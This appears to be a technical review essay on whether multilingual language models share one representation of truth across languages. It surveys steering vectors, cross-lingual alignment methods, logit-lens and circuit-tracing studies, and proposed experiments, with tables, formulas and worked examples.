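Random vectors alone are too weak a control, because language vectors can change a model's output in ways that random ones can't. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a language vector switched the output of Qwen 3.5 2B between Chinese and English, while random vectors of the same length did not. Language vectors can also improve answers. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), a model tested on mathematics problems in 12 languages averaged 65.9% accuracy with each language's own vector, 62.4% with random vectors and 62.1%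 with the vector of the most distant language. A truth vector that raised accuracy in German by three points would therefore prove little unless a language-only vector failed to do the same.

The table shows how to interpret the main possible results for German answers, assuming that random vectors have no effect.

| English truth vector | German truth vector | Language-only vector | Interpretation |
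|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | No effect | The model uses a truth representation common to both languages |
| No effect | Helps | No effect | German answers depend on a different representation |
| Helps | Helps | Helps as much | More English-like processing could explain the gain |
| No effect | No effect | Any | Truth steering doesn't work in German, so the test is uninformative |

Counting correct answers may miss small effects. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more sensitive measure, which compares the correct answer with random control tokens. Suppose the model must name Lyon's country in German, and "Frankreich" has a log-probability of −1.5 after a push along v_E and −2.1 after the opposite push, a difference of 0.6. If the difference for a random word is 0.2, the effect specific to the correct answer is 0.4. A plausible wrong answer such as "Polen"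 would be a stricter control, since a vector might make every country's name more likely.

### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have run this test for truth with all the controls. An appendix to *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) comes close in one respect, because it fits a variant of ITI on Catalan and applies it in English. However, the purpose was to insert particular facts, not to make answers more truthful in general. The variant also averages the activations of truthful sentences, whereas v_E subtracts the activations of false ones. An average of Catalan sentences contains everything they have in common, including their language. Subtracting false sentences in the same language removes most of these shared features.

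Sun and Moens (2026), in *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion*, test a method they call ITI on eight multilingual benchmarks. They built its vectors from parallel sentences in different languages rather than from true and false sentences, so the results don't concern truth steering either.

The test questions already exist in several languages. Calvo Figueras and colleagues provide professional translations of TruthfulQA, and *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) provides versions in eight languages, including Arabic, Thai and Japanese. GPT-4 produced the translations for the 2024 paper. Three native speakers voted on each one and accepted 96.4% of them, and the researchers corrected the rest.

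A greater obstacle is that truth steering has limited effects even within one language. Ying and colleagues think that even their more successful, specific directions mainly made the model more confident in answers it already had right and did not correct wrong ones. If the same is true in German, an English truth vector could act on a fully shared representation and still leave the number of correct answers unchanged.

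### Steering that does transfer between languages

Researchers have run a test for negation that is close to the decisive one. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* computed a direction in each of four languages from 150 pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation. It then added or subtracted the direction at a sentence's tokens while the model translated that sentence. A translation counted as a success only if it reversed the negation, stayed in the requested language, contained no garbled text and kept the rest of the content.

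Across six models and four languages, the English direction added a negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed one in 77% to 99%. Random directions typically succeeded in 0% of cases. In three of the models, the same English direction also worked at least 85% of the time on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to choose it.

The direction also affects negation expressed without the word "not". In 44 cases, the models had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them.

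These results show that a single direction can control an abstract feature of meaning in several languages, but they don't show that truth works the same way, because a model can translate "Lyon is not in France" without evaluating whether it is true. The paper also cites earlier work that found a universal refusal direction, which affects whether a model declines a request in any language. A vector can promote the typical wordings of negation and refusal. Because truthful answers have no wording in common, a truth vector would have to influence which fact the model retrieves, which is probably harder.

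In a study of grammar, Rahbar took a grammaticality direction from each of 17 languages and added it while the model processed the other languages. This strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences more than adding a random vector did. The size of the effect did not follow the grammatical distance between languages, although the accuracy of transferred probes did. Good probe transfer between English and German therefore does not guarantee that steering will transfer equally well.

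### Making English prompts produce another language's answers

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Some questions, such as the nationality of a person with two citizenships, have several valid answers, so the English answer being replaced was not necessarily wrong.

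Manev sampled each answer repeatedly and compared the resulting distributions P and Q by their Jensen–Shannon distance,

JSD(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log₂(P/M) over all answers. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If the model says "American" and "German" equally often in English but always says "German" in German, the distance is 0.56.

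The study compared four interventions. The simplest was a prompt that told the model to take the perspective of someone from the target group. Another used steering vectors derived from pairs of factual answers, one preferred in English and one preferred in the target language. The other two used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour one answer over another. One DPO version was trained on the same factual pairs and the other on cultural scenarios.

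The table gives the distance from the target language's answers on held-out questions, for the version of the pairs that produced the most reliable results. Lower distances are better.

| Target language | No intervention | Prompt | Steering | DPO, factual pairs | DPO, cultural scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.522 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 | 0.439 |
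| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 | 0.428 |

Prompting came closest to the target in all three languages. Every method had a statistically significant effect in Bulgarian and German, but none did in Spanish. Manev also built the pairs in two other ways. Across all nine combinations of language and pairing, prompting was best in five, DPO on factual pairs in three, and steering in one.

Steering also did the most damage to answers about ordinary facts that needed no correction. One Bulgarian vector made these answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36, and a Spanish vector made them worse for 234 and better for 58. Prompting and DPO changed them very little.

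Manev concludes that inconsistency between languages is at least partly a selection problem, where the model has the other language's answer available but doesn't choose it when asked in English. That seems right, because none of these interventions teaches the model new facts about the test subjects. But some of the gain may come from a hint, since telling the model to answer as a German could make "German" a more likely nationality regardless of what the model would answer in German. The steering vectors may carry the same hint, because many of the answers preferred in German probably relate to Germany. Results for occupations alone would be more convincing than results that include nationality.

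The same problem affects the test of cultural transfer. Given everyday scenarios, the unmodified model chose the option typical of the target culture 32.7% of the time. Prompting raised this to 86.0%, steering raised it only to 33.3%, and DPO left it unchanged. The high score for prompting is less informative than the low score for steering, because a model told to act as a Bulgarian needs only to recognise the Bulgarian option. The steering result shows that the vectors had captured a preference among particular answers, not a general Bulgarian perspective.

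### Moving activations towards English

Other methods try to improve non-English answers by making the model's activations more like those for English. One of these, Wang and colleagues' INCLINE, adds a least-squares estimate of the English activation to the original. When Sun and Moens retested INCLINE on four model families, it raised the average score over eight benchmarks by 1.3 points, though scores on two fell slightly.

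INCLINE needs a separate map for each language. Sun and Moens propose centroid fusion, which combines the maps into one. For each language s, they subtract the identity matrix I from its map W_s, which leaves only the change that the map makes:

ΔW_s = W_s − I.

They average these changes, discard the languages furthest from the average and average the rest to get ΔW. The model then replaces each activation h with

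h + αΔWh,

whatever the input language. The table gives scores averaged over the four families. Factual editing is the benchmark closest to the subject of factual answers.

| Method | Average of eight benchmarks | Factual editing |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 48.9 | 40.0 |
| INCLINE | 50.2 | 40.6 |
| Centroid fusion | 51.8 | 41.1 |
| Translating the input into English first | 47.6 | 42.8 |

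Centroid fusion beats INCLINE by 1.6 points on average. The 3.378-point gain in the paper's abstract is for a single cause-and-effect benchmark. On factual editing, translating the input first works better than either intervention. Translation's overall average is low mainly because two of the eight benchmarks are translation tasks.

Sun and Moens take the success of a single map for all languages as support for a shared structure, since a map fitted to each language might be expected to do better. But averaging could also help by reducing the noise in each map. Some of the agreement between the maps may also be unrelated to meaning. In directions that no language's sentence pairs reach, every least-squares map is zero and ΔW_s equals −I, so the changes agree perfectly. Fusing maps fitted on scrambled pairs would show how much of the gain depends on matching the right sentences.

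Latent-space intervention (Ghorbanpour, Fierro and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders instead of linear maps. It trains one at each layer to compress and reconstruct activations while aligning different languages in the compressed space. Ahmad and colleagues compared its published results with those of their own rotation, using the same data and scoring code. On KLAR, a test of factual recall, latent-space intervention raised accuracy by 0.44 points and agreement with English by 1.02 points, while the rotation raised them by 5.63 and 5.48 points.

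The rotation's gain in accuracy matters more here than its gain in agreement across languages, because a model can also raise agreement by repeating its English mistakes in other languages.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, targeted factual recall more narrowly. They found that errors arise when the model doesn't sufficiently engage the mechanism it uses to recall facts in English, or when it translates the English answer wrongly. They added one vector to address each problem, using the same two vectors for every language. Adding both vectors raised recall by more than 35% in the weakest language. This is good evidence that models can recall facts in different languages through a shared, English-centred mechanism. But a model could share this mechanism across languages and still represent whether a statement is true differently in each.

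None of these methods isolates truth, because mapping a German activation onto an English one changes everything the activation encodes, including topic, grammar and language. Centroid fusion and INCLINE also improved translation and tests of whether one sentence follows from another, which suggests that they help the model process other languages in general. When such a method makes answers more accurate, it shows that the model could do more with German input than it normally does, but not which part of the activation mattered.

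A simple language vector can appear to help for the wrong reasons. Ahmad and colleagues used one in an earlier version of their study but abandoned it after it failed a comparison with a version fitted on scrambled pairs in four of six models.

With a small change, these methods could test whether the truth signal causes the gain. The researcher would apply the map only along the English truth direction, leaving the rest of the German activation alone, and then apply it to everything except that direction. If the first version produced most of the gain and the second produced very little, the truth signal would be responsible.

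### Training on translations and on truth

Srey and colleagues apply a similar idea in training. They compute a statement's log-probability after the factual prompt and after the non-factual prompt. The difference between the two is the statement's truth score, and their sum reflects how probable the wording is under either prompt. Training moves the difference towards that of the statement's English translation but does not constrain the sum.

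For example, suppose the English sentence about Lyon has coordinates of −2.0 and −2.6, a difference of 0.6, and the Hindi one has −3.1 and −3.2, a difference of 0.1. Moving the Hindi sentence to −2.85 and −3.45 gives it the same difference as the English sentence but keeps the sum of its coordinates at −6.3. Srey and colleagues report that, without using truth labels in the target language, the method separates true from false statements better and makes open-ended answers more factual.

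This is the only method here that aligns languages along truth alone. The English scores it copies are imperfect, so it can pass on English errors. Because training changes the weights, success shows that the model can learn to treat truth alike in two languages, but doesn't show that it did so before training.

Earlier work relied on translation alone. FaMSS, the method in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*, aims to spread truthfulness from one language to another by selecting a subset of languages and training the model to translate. The model doesn't learn from translation which statements are true, so any gain in truthfulness would have to come from a closer connection between the languages.

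Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on translated questions alone, and the accuracy of their probes for false premises rose by 2.3 points on average. This is some evidence that the training made information about false premises easier to read across languages, but probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model's answers improved.

*PolyFact* measured models' answers after training OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with several methods, using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training but not the most consistent answers. DCO, which trains for consistency, improved it most, but the gain did not carry over to free-form answers. A form of reinforcement learning that pools rewards across languages transferred best to free-form answers and to new languages when the starting model was multilingual. It also seemed to make the model's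 internal processing less specific to each language.

*PolyFact* treats that last finding as an association, so it remains unclear whether more shared processing caused the better answers. Steering the model before and after training could help settle this. If an English truth vector changed the model's answers in another language only after training, then training would have made the model use the same representation of truth in both languages.

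## Is there a conceptual space common to all languages?

If multilingual models represented all meaning in one common format, a truth direction shared by English and German would be no surprise. There are three main positions on whether they do. The first is that a model uses English, or whichever language dominates its training text, as a pivot, converting its input to that language, working in it and converting the result back. The second is that the middle layers use concepts that belong to no particular language. The third is that languages share some of the model's mechanisms, while others are specific to each language.

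If the model converts other languages into English or into language-neutral concepts, the German sentence about Lyon would have much the same representation in the middle layers as the English one, and a common truth direction would follow almost automatically. If the languages share only some of their processing, a common truth direction would depend on whether the shared part includes judging truth.

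### Reading middle layers through the output vocabulary

Much of the evidence for an English pivot goes back to Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They studied Llama 2, whose mostly English training text was only 0.13% Chinese, using a technique called the logit lens. It multiplies the activation h_l of an intermediate layer by the output matrix U, which the model itself uses only after the last layer,

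scores at layer l = U h_l,

to find out which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave "fleur", for which the right answer is 花. Wendler and colleagues used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could compare the scores of 花 and "flower" directly at every layer. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, they found three phases:

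| Layers | Entropy of the lens's predictions | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, out of a possible 15 | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, though the model looks as if it is translating from French to Chinese through English.

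A toy example shows how that could produce the same readings. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, for the concept of a flower, the language and the context. The output vector for "flower" is (1, −1, 0) and the one for 花 is (0.6, 1, 0). A middle-layer activation of (5, 0, 9) gives "flower" a score of 5 and 花 a score of 3, so the lens makes the English word about seven times as likely as the Chinese one. But the activation isn't marked as English, because its language coordinate is 0. If the last layers raise that coordinate to 2, the scores become 3 and 5, and the Chinese word becomes more likely.

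The context coordinate has no effect on either score, so the lens cannot detect it. Wendler and colleagues measured how much of an activation lies in directions that affect the output scores, on a scale where the vocabulary's own vectors average 100%. The figure was around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, which means the lens does not show most of what a middle layer holds.

Later work showed that the apparent pivot depends on the languages in the training text. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, applied the lens to Llama 3 as it read 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. Between layers 17 and 31, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word itself. Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern, with Chinese words scoring higher in the middle layers when the model read English. In BLOOM, which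 was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, no language clearly led, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

English has no special role in multilingual models generally. The BLOOM result also counts somewhat against the idea that models pivot through whichever language is dominant. By itself, though, it is weak evidence for language-neutral concepts, because the lens may have failed to read that model.

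### Translations with similar activations

Wu and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't use the output vocabulary. Their hypothesis takes its name from a theory in neuroscience, in which a central hub in the brain combines information from sight, hearing and other senses. A language model would have such a hub if sentences with the same meaning had similar activations whatever their language. For an English sentence e, its Chinese translation c and an unrelated Chinese sentence u, this means

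cos(h(e), h(c)) > cos(h(e), h(u)).

This held on average for 5,260 professionally translated sentence pairs in Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM, with the largest gap in the middle layers. BLOOM thus seems to have a common space, even though the lens showed no dominant language in that model. These middle layers are roughly the ones where probes for false premises transferred best.

However, similar topics are enough to pass the test. The false sentence "Die Stadt Lyon liegt in Polen" ("The city of Lyon is in Poland") would probably be closer to the true sentence "The city of Lyon is in France" than a German sentence about football would be.

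Wu and colleagues used a stricter control in an English-only experiment. They paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation for who did what to whom, then swapped the two names in the notation. The swapped notation contained the same words but no longer matched the sentence's meaning. In the Llama models, the sentence's activations were still more similar to those for the correct notation than to those for the swapped one. BLOOM did little better than chance. A similar test for truth would compare an English statement with its German translation and with a false version of that translation.

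They also checked whether the models use the common space. The difference between the activations for "Good" and "Bad" in English changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese continuations about as effectively as the difference for the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words. The directions for negation described earlier behave similarly.

### Swapping one concept for another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a model handles the concept and the language separately. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts. One asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the book prompt into the same position in the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and let the model finish the lemon prompt.

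| Layer of the swap | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Swapping the activation in the lowest layers doesn't change the output. From layer 12, the swap changes the output's language but not its concept, so by then the activation must encode the output language but not yet the word to translate. From layer 17, it changes both. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on factual recall found the opposite.

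Given these results, the model might store a concept independently of language, or it might store a German "book" and convert it with machinery specific to German and Italian. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages, then inserted the average where the French word for "lemon" had been. They reasoned that averaging should disrupt the model's output if the concepts were language-specific, but not if the prompts shared a language-neutral concept.

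The model still produced "book" in Chinese, and with a higher probability than when the activation came from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this increase. The effect also appeared in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. The models could also define an averaged concept about as well as when the prompt named it normally.

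This is strong evidence for a component common to several languages, but not for a concept that is entirely neutral. Suppose the activation for concept c in language L is

h = z_c + z_L + z_(c,L),

where z_c depends only on the concept, z_L only on the language, and z_(c,L) is specific to that concept in that language. If the specific parts for five languages are equally long and perpendicular to each other, averaging cuts their squared length to a fifth and leaves z_c untouched. The average could then work better than any single activation even if z_(c,L) was originally as large as z_c. That would be partial sharing.

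A model that used English as a pivot could also pass the test. If it turned every language's word for "book" into the English concept, averaging five copies of that concept would do no harm. Dumas and colleagues also tested only simple, picturable concepts. They did not test words with no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods).

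### Tracing concepts through a model

In a 2025 analysis published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced the intermediate steps between Claude 3.5 Haiku's input and output. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks that breaks activations into features, each responding to a recognisable kind of input. They estimated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. The prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

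In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language and selected the right word. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed minor contributions, so the computation is similar but not identical.

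Interventions confirmed the main parts of the circuit. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, made the model produce a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" made it produce the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap used six times the features' normal strength, and its effect became dominant at about four times in each language, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism. The method also doesn't capture how features change what the attention blocks attend to, which mattered in this circuit.

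To see whether the finding was general, the researchers compared the features active on whole paragraphs and on their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, so 60 common features out of 140 would give 0.43. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. The overlap was also larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets.

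The features for largeness still had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which relied more on language-specific features. As in the toy example above, the concept is neutral but its default output is English. This also reconciles much of the logit-lens evidence with neutral concepts.

#### A model with no English

A more direct way to test for an English pivot is to remove English from the training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

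For each feature, they counted the sequences in which it was active in each language and turned the counts into shares p_L. The feature's multilingual score is the entropy

H = −Σ p_L log p_L,

scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With five languages, a feature active equally often in all of them scores 1, one active in only two of them scores 0.43, and one active in a single language scores 0.

In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so a shared space in the middle layers doesn't require English or any dominant language. The models' training text also had a common subject matter, so Harrasse and colleagues go too far in calling this space an architectural property. Depth also seems to matter, because their four-layer models didn't show the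 pattern.

The score also doesn't measure what a feature means, so a feature that responded to commas in every language would score 1. The traced circuits are better evidence because their middle layers contained clusters of features that linked equivalent words. Those clusters are consistent with neutral concepts, but English still had some influence. As English's share of the training text grew, the overlap between other languages' specific features and the English ones rose from 77% to 84%.

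### What stays specific to a language

The strongest argument against a common space is that the language of a text can be identified from a model's activations at every layer. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* trained linear classifiers to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese using the last token's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 20% (chance) before the first layer and 99.8% after it, and it stayed high through the final layer.

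The paper's headline average of 99.8% is too high for the six models together. Its detailed results average 96.2% for Llama but only 85.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, where accuracy for Chinese reached 71.6%. These averages seem to include the near-chance accuracy before the first layer, but excluding it would raise GPT-OSS's average only to about 88%. Language is easy to read in most layers of most models, but not perfectly in all of them.

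Like the language offset earlier, this is compatible with common content, because in the formula for concepts, z_L can identify the language while z_c stays the same. The model has to keep some record of the language, or it couldn't answer a German question in German. The middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku processed language and content in parallel.

What would count against common content is a large specific part, z_(c,L). For truth, the corresponding formula is

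h = μ_L + τ(t + t_L),

where μ_L is the language's mean activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, t is the common part of the truth direction and t_L the part specific to that language. A language classifier can succeed by reading μ_L alone, so its accuracy says nothing about the size of t_L. A truth probe tested in a new language does depend on it.

Some circuitry is clearly specific to individual languages. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, circuits for predicting determiners, such as the German "der" and "die", remained largely separate for each language, as did many features in the first and last layers. This makes sense, since processing Chinese doesn't require a mechanism for German gender. *The Same but Different* examined whether models use common circuitry where English and Chinese grammar work alike and different circuitry where they don't, and found evidence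 of the same circuit where they work alike. Partial sharing thus describes grammar well, but a statement's truth doesn't vary between languages as its grammar does, so there is less reason for models to process it separately in each.

### Where factual recall breaks down

Models don't recall a fact equally well in every language, though they should come close if the middle layers are common to all languages. Lu and colleagues looked for where recall fails in Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote 477 facts of ten kinds, such as a country's main religion or a musician's instrument, in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. They then used the logit lens to track the rank of the English answer and of the answer in the prompt's language.

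When the model answered correctly, the English answer began to climb at around layer 10 and reached the top at layer 21. The answer in the prompt's language overtook it only in the last layers. The errors fell into two groups, which give the following shares of all prompts:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 21.3% |
| Correct English answer in the middle, wrong final answer | 17.1% |
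| No correct English answer in the middle | 61.6% |

In the second row, the model seems to have retrieved the answer but failed to convert it to the target language. Poor translation ability doesn't fully explain the failure, because the model translated 56.1% of the answers correctly when prompted to. It used the same late layers for these translation prompts as for recall, but the activation patterns differed, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.5.

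The last row is much larger and harder to explain. Lu and colleagues attribute it to the model making only weak use, in other languages, of the mechanism that recalls facts in English. The word for the relation, such as "religion", was the lens's top prediction at layer 16 for 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in the other languages. But some of these failures may instead occur because the model doesn't know the fact in any language or, as the work on entity names suggests, doesn't recognise the subject's name.

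Lu and colleagues describe the whole process as English-centred. Their lens readings can't establish that, because a neutral concept of Buddhism would also appear first as the English word, as in the toy example. The two vectors that improved recall don't establish it either. One was the average activation from prompts with five worked examples, and the other was the difference between translation and recall prompts. Both drew on several languages, so they may have helped the model identify the task without making its processing more English.

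The study covers one small model. Harrasse and colleagues, who used even smaller models, also found much of the problem outside the middle layers that languages share. Fine-tuning on Arabic, Chinese or German changed the late layers most, where language-specific features produce the output. Arabic had an extra problem at the input, because the tokenizer split its words into small fragments and the layers up to the third mostly reassembled them.

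### Models that never shared any training

Joint training is the obvious explanation for common representations, since one set of weights has to process every language. Zhou and colleagues tested in August 2026 whether it is necessary. As described earlier, a rotation could match translated sentences between models that had each been trained on a single language. They also measured how similar the models were before fitting any map, using a score called CKA. If row i of the matrices X and Y holds the centred activations for sentence i in the two models, the linear version is

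CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The similarity score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. In effect, it measures whether sentences that are close together in the English model have translations that are close together in the German model.

Across 36 pairs of languages, the similarity of last-layer representations, measured by CKA, averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the researchers scrambled the sentence pairs. Comparisons between five larger models from different research groups showed a similar gap, 0.71 against 0.18. Similarity rose as the amount of training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and was lower for languages with more different syntax (correlation −0.64).

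Zhou and colleagues gave every language a model trained on a comparable amount of text. When paired with English, Swahili, Tagalog, Uzbek and Amharic had gaps of 0.39 to 0.58 between translated and scrambled pairs, compared with 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese. So low-resource languages may align poorly in ordinary multilingual models more because those models are trained on little text in them than because of the languages themselves.

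Because these models weren't trained jointly, their alignment must come from their similar design and from what the texts have in common, such as the world they describe and the way human languages describe it. This supports the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a similar picture of reality as they improve. Zhou and colleagues suggest that multilingual models get part of their common structure from these sources and the rest from joint training.

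Languages can share a structure without sharing a space. Separately trained models agree only up to a rotation, like Smith and colleagues' two maps of England. Inserting English activations into another language's model without rotating them pushed its answers the wrong way more than half the time. Only joint training can give two languages the same coordinates, and Doshi and colleagues showed with artificial languages that it doesn't always do so. Convergence alone therefore would not predict the success of Xiao and colleagues' uncorrected probes on multilingual models.

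### What truth would add

Nearly all the experiments on concepts use single words such as "book", "lemon" and "small", but truth is a property of whole statements. A model could represent each of Lyon, France and Poland the same way in every language and still have no common representation of which statements about them are true.

A small proof makes the difference precise. Take four statements: Lyon is in France, Warsaw is in Poland, Lyon is in Poland and Warsaw is in France. Suppose the final activation were merely a sum of the concepts in the statement. A linear probe would then add one number for the city and one for the country, say a for Lyon, b for Warsaw, c for France and d for Poland, and compare the total with a threshold k. To classify the true statements correctly, it needs

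a + c > k and b + d > k, so a + b + c + d > 2k.

For the false ones, it needs

a + d < k and b + c < k, so a + b + c + d < 2k.

A linear probe can correctly classify all four statements that pair two cities with two countries only if the model has already combined the city with the country and recorded whether they match. If a probe trained in one language also works in Thai, the model has recorded the result of that comparison in a similar place for both languages. This would be evidence that the languages share a representation of truth as well as of word meanings, provided that tests with negated statements show the probe isn't just detecting how familiar a statement is.

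Some evidence suggests that models put the results of other computations in a common space. Wu and colleagues found that the activations for "5+3" were more similar to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. This evidence is only suggestive, because sums with the same value also tend to contain numbers of similar size.

#### One judgement or several

A truth direction shared perfectly across languages could arise in at least three ways. The model might have a single language-neutral mechanism for assessing truth, learned from all its languages. It might instead map every language onto common concepts and then apply a mechanism learned mainly from English. Or it might assess truth separately in each language and store the results in similar places. Probe transfer between languages can't distinguish these possibilities, but other observations could.

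| Observation | Neutral judgement | English-centred judgement | Separate judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the parts that judge English statements | Harms every language | Harms every language | Harms mainly English |
| First layer where truth is readable in Thai | After the concepts align | After the concepts align | Possibly before |
| Facts the model knows only from Thai text | Same truth direction as other facts | Weak or no signal along the English direction | Readable with a Thai probe |
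| Truth directions in Baichuan-2 | No language at the centre | Chinese at the centre | No particular centre |

The concept swap used by Dumas and colleagues would be a good first check that the model's truth judgement uses concepts shared across languages. The researcher would take the activation for Warsaw from a Chinese sentence and insert it at "Lyon" in two German statements, one placing Lyon in France and the other in Poland. If the concepts are shared, a truth probe trained on English should then rate the first statement lower and the second higher. Damage from the swap alone would be unlikely to cause both changes.

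The geometry of the truth directions could show which language, if any, is at the centre. Suppose the directions for Thai and Arabic each have a cosine of 0.90 with the English one. If English is the centre, so that Thai and Arabic have nothing in common beyond what each has in common with English, their cosine with each other should be

0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

If the centre is a neutral direction, and the truth directions for English, Thai and Arabic each have a cosine of 0.95 with it, then Thai and Arabic should have a cosine of 0.95², or 0.90, with each other, the same as either has with English. The languages compared should be unrelated, because related languages such as German and Dutch could have similar directions regardless of the centre. The cosines must also be corrected for noise, because a poorly estimated English direction would make an English centre look neutral.

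Existing results suggest a bias towards English when the model states its verdict, since Ahmad and colleagues found that rotating towards English helped and rotating away from it did harm. But the models had to answer with English words, and all of them except Qwen and DeepSeek came from American or European developers. Running both rotations in Baichuan-2, with verdict words in Chinese and then in English, would show whether the judgement depends on the model's main training language or only on the language of the answer.
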